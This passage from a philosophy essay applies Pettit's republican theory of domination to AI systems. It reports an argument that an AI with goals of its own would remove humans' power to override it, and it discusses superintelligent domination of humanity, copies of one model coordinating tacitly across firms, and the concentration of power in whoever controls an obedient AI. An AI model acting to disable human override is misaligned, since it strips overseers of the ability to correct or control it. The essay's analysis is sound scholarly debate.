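People in the middle of a lapse may not know whether it is temporary or permanent. According to the paper, failure to recover by some date doesn't prove that a loss is permanent, and proof requires an account of why every realistic route back has closed. That is right, but failure is still evidence. Suppose people start out thinking there is a 90% chance that they can restore a benefit, with a 50% chance of succeeding each year, and a 10% chance that they can't restore it at all. After five years of failure, they should put the chance that they can't at about 78%, so it would be unwise to wait for proof.

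The power to restore a benefit could also provoke its loss. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that an AI system with a goal of its own has a reason to remove any human power to override it, even if it has nothing against humans, because it can't put a limit on the probability that they will use that power. The argument is weaker if the goal depends closely on human welfare. In the simple model, λ would have to rise from 1% to nearly 30% a year before people who could restore the benefit fared worse over a century than people who couldn't. But a system that acted for this reason would attack the override itself, so the lapses it added would mostly be permanent.

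### The kindly master

So far the security of a benefit has been a matter of the odds of keeping it. Philip Pettit, the best-known living defender of the republican theory of freedom, thinks something can be badly wrong even when those odds are excellent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a standard example of a well-meaning master who has the legal right to whip his slaves for fun but mostly leaves them alone. If freedom were just the absence of interference, these slaves would have a good deal of it. Republicans say they are unfree because they have a master.

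Pettit (2026) explains in *Domination and Subordination* that a person suffers domination in a choice if another agent has the power to interfere in it more or less at will. Interfering includes removing an option, penalizing it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Suppose an employer could sack a woman for speaking for or against the government, but lets her say what she likes at election time. She has latitude but not freedom, because she speaks with the employer's permission. This is true even if she doesn't know about the employer's power. If she learned of it years later, she would be right to conclude she had been less free than she thought.

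Robert Goodin and Frank Jackson, and separately Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, reply that the probability of interference is what matters. Goldwater notes in an article for the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy* that Carter and Kramer concede that, on their view, whether a slave will suffer interference is a matter of empirical probability, not conceptual necessity. They can still explain why slavery is so bad. Most masters do interfere, and a slave who has to flatter his master before he can speak has lost the option of speaking without flattery.

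The philosopher Gerald Gaus imagined a case that makes Pettit's view look extravagant, in which a former Soviet general secretly kept control of a nuclear missile. The general makes everyone less safe, but it is odd to say that everyone is therefore less free, including people whose lives the missile never affects.

Pettit's main objection to the view that freedom depends on the probability of interference is that it would let a slave make himself freer by flattery. A slave who grovels might cut his chance of a whipping this year from 30% to 3%, but it seems absurd to say that this makes him freer. Pettit holds that freedom requires open doors and also, in a line that *Digital Domination* (2025) quotes, "no doorkeeper who can close a door". Carter and Kramer can reply that the groveller gave up his dignity, and many options with it, so he may not be freer overall. But this reply doesn't cover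 a slave whose master simply likes him. If that master were certain never to interfere, Carter and Kramer would have to say that the master's power took nothing from the slave's freedom.

Pettit thinks people have enough security if they can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. This doesn't require interference to be impossible, and he accepts that social norms or the prospect of ostracism may be enough to restrain the rich. But he rejects security that depends on goodwill. *The Veto Variable* quotes his contrast between people who escape interference "because the powers that be quite like you" and people who are more or less invulnerable to it.

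Two tenants might each face a 1% chance of eviction this year, one because her landlord is fond of her and the other because she has a strong lease. If both landlords suddenly came to dislike their tenants, the first tenant's chance of eviction would rise sharply and the second's would barely change. Dowding's test for power, which varies what other people want, would also distinguish them. Carter and Kramer could say that the 1% already includes the chance of a sudden dislike, and that is correct as a forecast of who will have to move out. But the first tenant has to know her landlord very well to be confident of her 1%, whereas the second only has to read her lease. People who depend on an AI system's goodwill are in the first tenant's position, but an AI system is much harder to know than a landlord.

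### Luck without a master

Systematic luck doesn't always involve domination. An English-speaking scientist in Leeds benefits from the custom of publishing in English, but nobody dominates her through it, because nobody can simply decide that scientists will stop. Her advantage could still end, for instance if machine translation became so good that the language of a paper no longer mattered. By contrast, the slaves of a devoted and immortal slaveholder would be dominated even though their good treatment was very secure, because it would depend entirely on his discretion.

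For most benefits from AI-run systems, many agents could each withdraw a small part. If twenty firms wash a city's streets to keep their robots' cameras clean, no single firm could bring back the soot by stopping, but all twenty together could. Dowding raised this difficulty for Pettit's theory in 2011. Some coalition of others could always stop a person from doing what she wants, so domination threatens to be everywhere and no longer worth complaining about.

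The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) describes several ways to limit which groups count as able to dominate. Pettit and Christian List count only groups that are organised to act as a single agent. Frank Lovett adds "latent teams", whose members have made no agreement but are ready to act together. A class of students could drive their professor out of the room, but they are not a latent team, because no student has reason to expect the others to join in. The diners and staff of an expensive restaurant are one, because a homeless man who walks in to use the toilet can expect them to unite against him at once.

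If copies of one AI model run twenty firms in a market, they could all reach the same decision within a second of each other without exchanging a message. The firms would look like independent providers but be able to act as a group. Regulators could check for this by giving the systems in different firms the same hypothetical choice and measuring how often their answers differ.

Some philosophers think that a social structure can dominate people even when no particular agent does. Nineteenth-century labour republicans argued that a worker who could leave any boss, but couldn't earn a living without one, was unfree even before she chose a boss. Pettit and Lovett reply that only agents dominate, though structures give them the power to do so. A woman who can leave any AI provider but can't manage her life without one is in much the same position as the worker. Whether or not this counts as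 domination, she has lost something, because she may have to accept terms that all the providers share and that no single provider could have forced on her.

### The AI system, its owner or nobody

We can find out who holds power over a benefit by asking who could end it by changing their mind. Pettit holds that this must be an agent that knows about its power, since an agent that didn't know couldn't use it. A spreadsheet therefore can't dominate anyone, but an AI system that makes plans and understands its own abilities possibly could. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) finds it plausible that a sufficiently intelligent AI system could dominate humanity if it wanted to.

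Republicans usually deal with a dominating institution by restructuring its oversight, narrowing its mandate or replacing its officials. People can tolerate independent central banks partly because legislators can change a bank's mandate, and occasionally do. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that such reforms have nothing to change when the power comes from a gap in ability. A superintelligent system would have an uncontrolled capacity to interfere no matter how its overseers were organised, and a formal right to override it would not help people who couldn't exercise that right.

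The philosopher Robert Sparrow concludes that even a friendly superintelligence would leave people unfree, like the pets of a kind owner. In *Freedom, AI and God* (2024), Morgan Luck replies that the same reasoning would make it bad news if God existed, since God could interfere in anyone's choices and nobody could overthrow him. Anyone who would welcome God's existence must therefore reject one of Sparrow's premises.

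Sparrow and Luck also disagree about a system whose designers made it incapable of wanting to harm people. Sparrow doubts that it would be an agent. Luck answers that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and nobody doubts that they are agents. He also argues that being "rightly dominated" might be good. In *There is no “AI” in “Freedom” or in “God”*, Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024) call this highly problematic if people understand how the system works, and even more so if they don't.

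The comparison with God leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which is that engineers would have to make an AI system friendly and everyone else would have to judge whether they had succeeded. The God in Luck's argument is perfectly good by definition, so the probability that his favour lapses is zero.

The obvious protection is for humans to keep the power to override AI systems at any time and for any reason. *The Veto Variable* points out that this is a clear example of the unchecked power that republicans object to. If the ideal of non-domination also protected AI systems, humans would be securing their own freedom by dominating them. The paper leaves open whether it does.

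An obedient AI system would leave the people who control it in charge. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) describes the AI as only the means of any coercion and the people who decide how to align it as the main potential coercers. Whether they actually coerce anyone depends on background conditions, perhaps including whether users can switch to another system. *Misalignment or misuse?* warns that a few people in control of an aligned AI with human-level or greater abilities would hold an unparalleled concentration of power. Making AI systems more obedient would therefore reduce the danger from the systems themselves but increase the danger from the people who control them.

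Pettit's 2026 paper is mainly a reply to Niko Kolodny, who objects less to domination than to subordination, which means standing beneath another person in a hierarchy. Kolodny thinks only individual human beings can be superior or subordinate in this sense, so an AI system couldn't be anyone's superior, though its owner could. Pettit infers from Kolodny's account that the stronger party could presumably end the subordination by refusing to use or endorse the power. Domination is harder to give up. Abizadeh points out that John Stuart Mill couldn't free his wife from his legal power over her unless the law changed. The well-meaning owner of a dominant AI company might be in the same position.

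The power may also belong to nobody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that when algorithms set warehouse and delivery workers' workloads, cut their paid hours and dismiss them, the workers may have something like a master even though no agent dominates them. The example isn't very convincing, because the company's managers could change the algorithms, so the workers are at the managers' mercy.

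A better example would be a fund whose software pays everyone $1,000 a month and which nobody can amend. No one could threaten to cut the payments, so on Pettit's view the recipients would have no master. But no one could raise the payments either, and if prices rose by 3% a year, after 50 years $1,000 would buy only what $228 buys today. Letting the recipients amend the fund by majority vote could solve this. Each of them would then depend on how the others voted, but Pettit could accept that if they all shared control equally.
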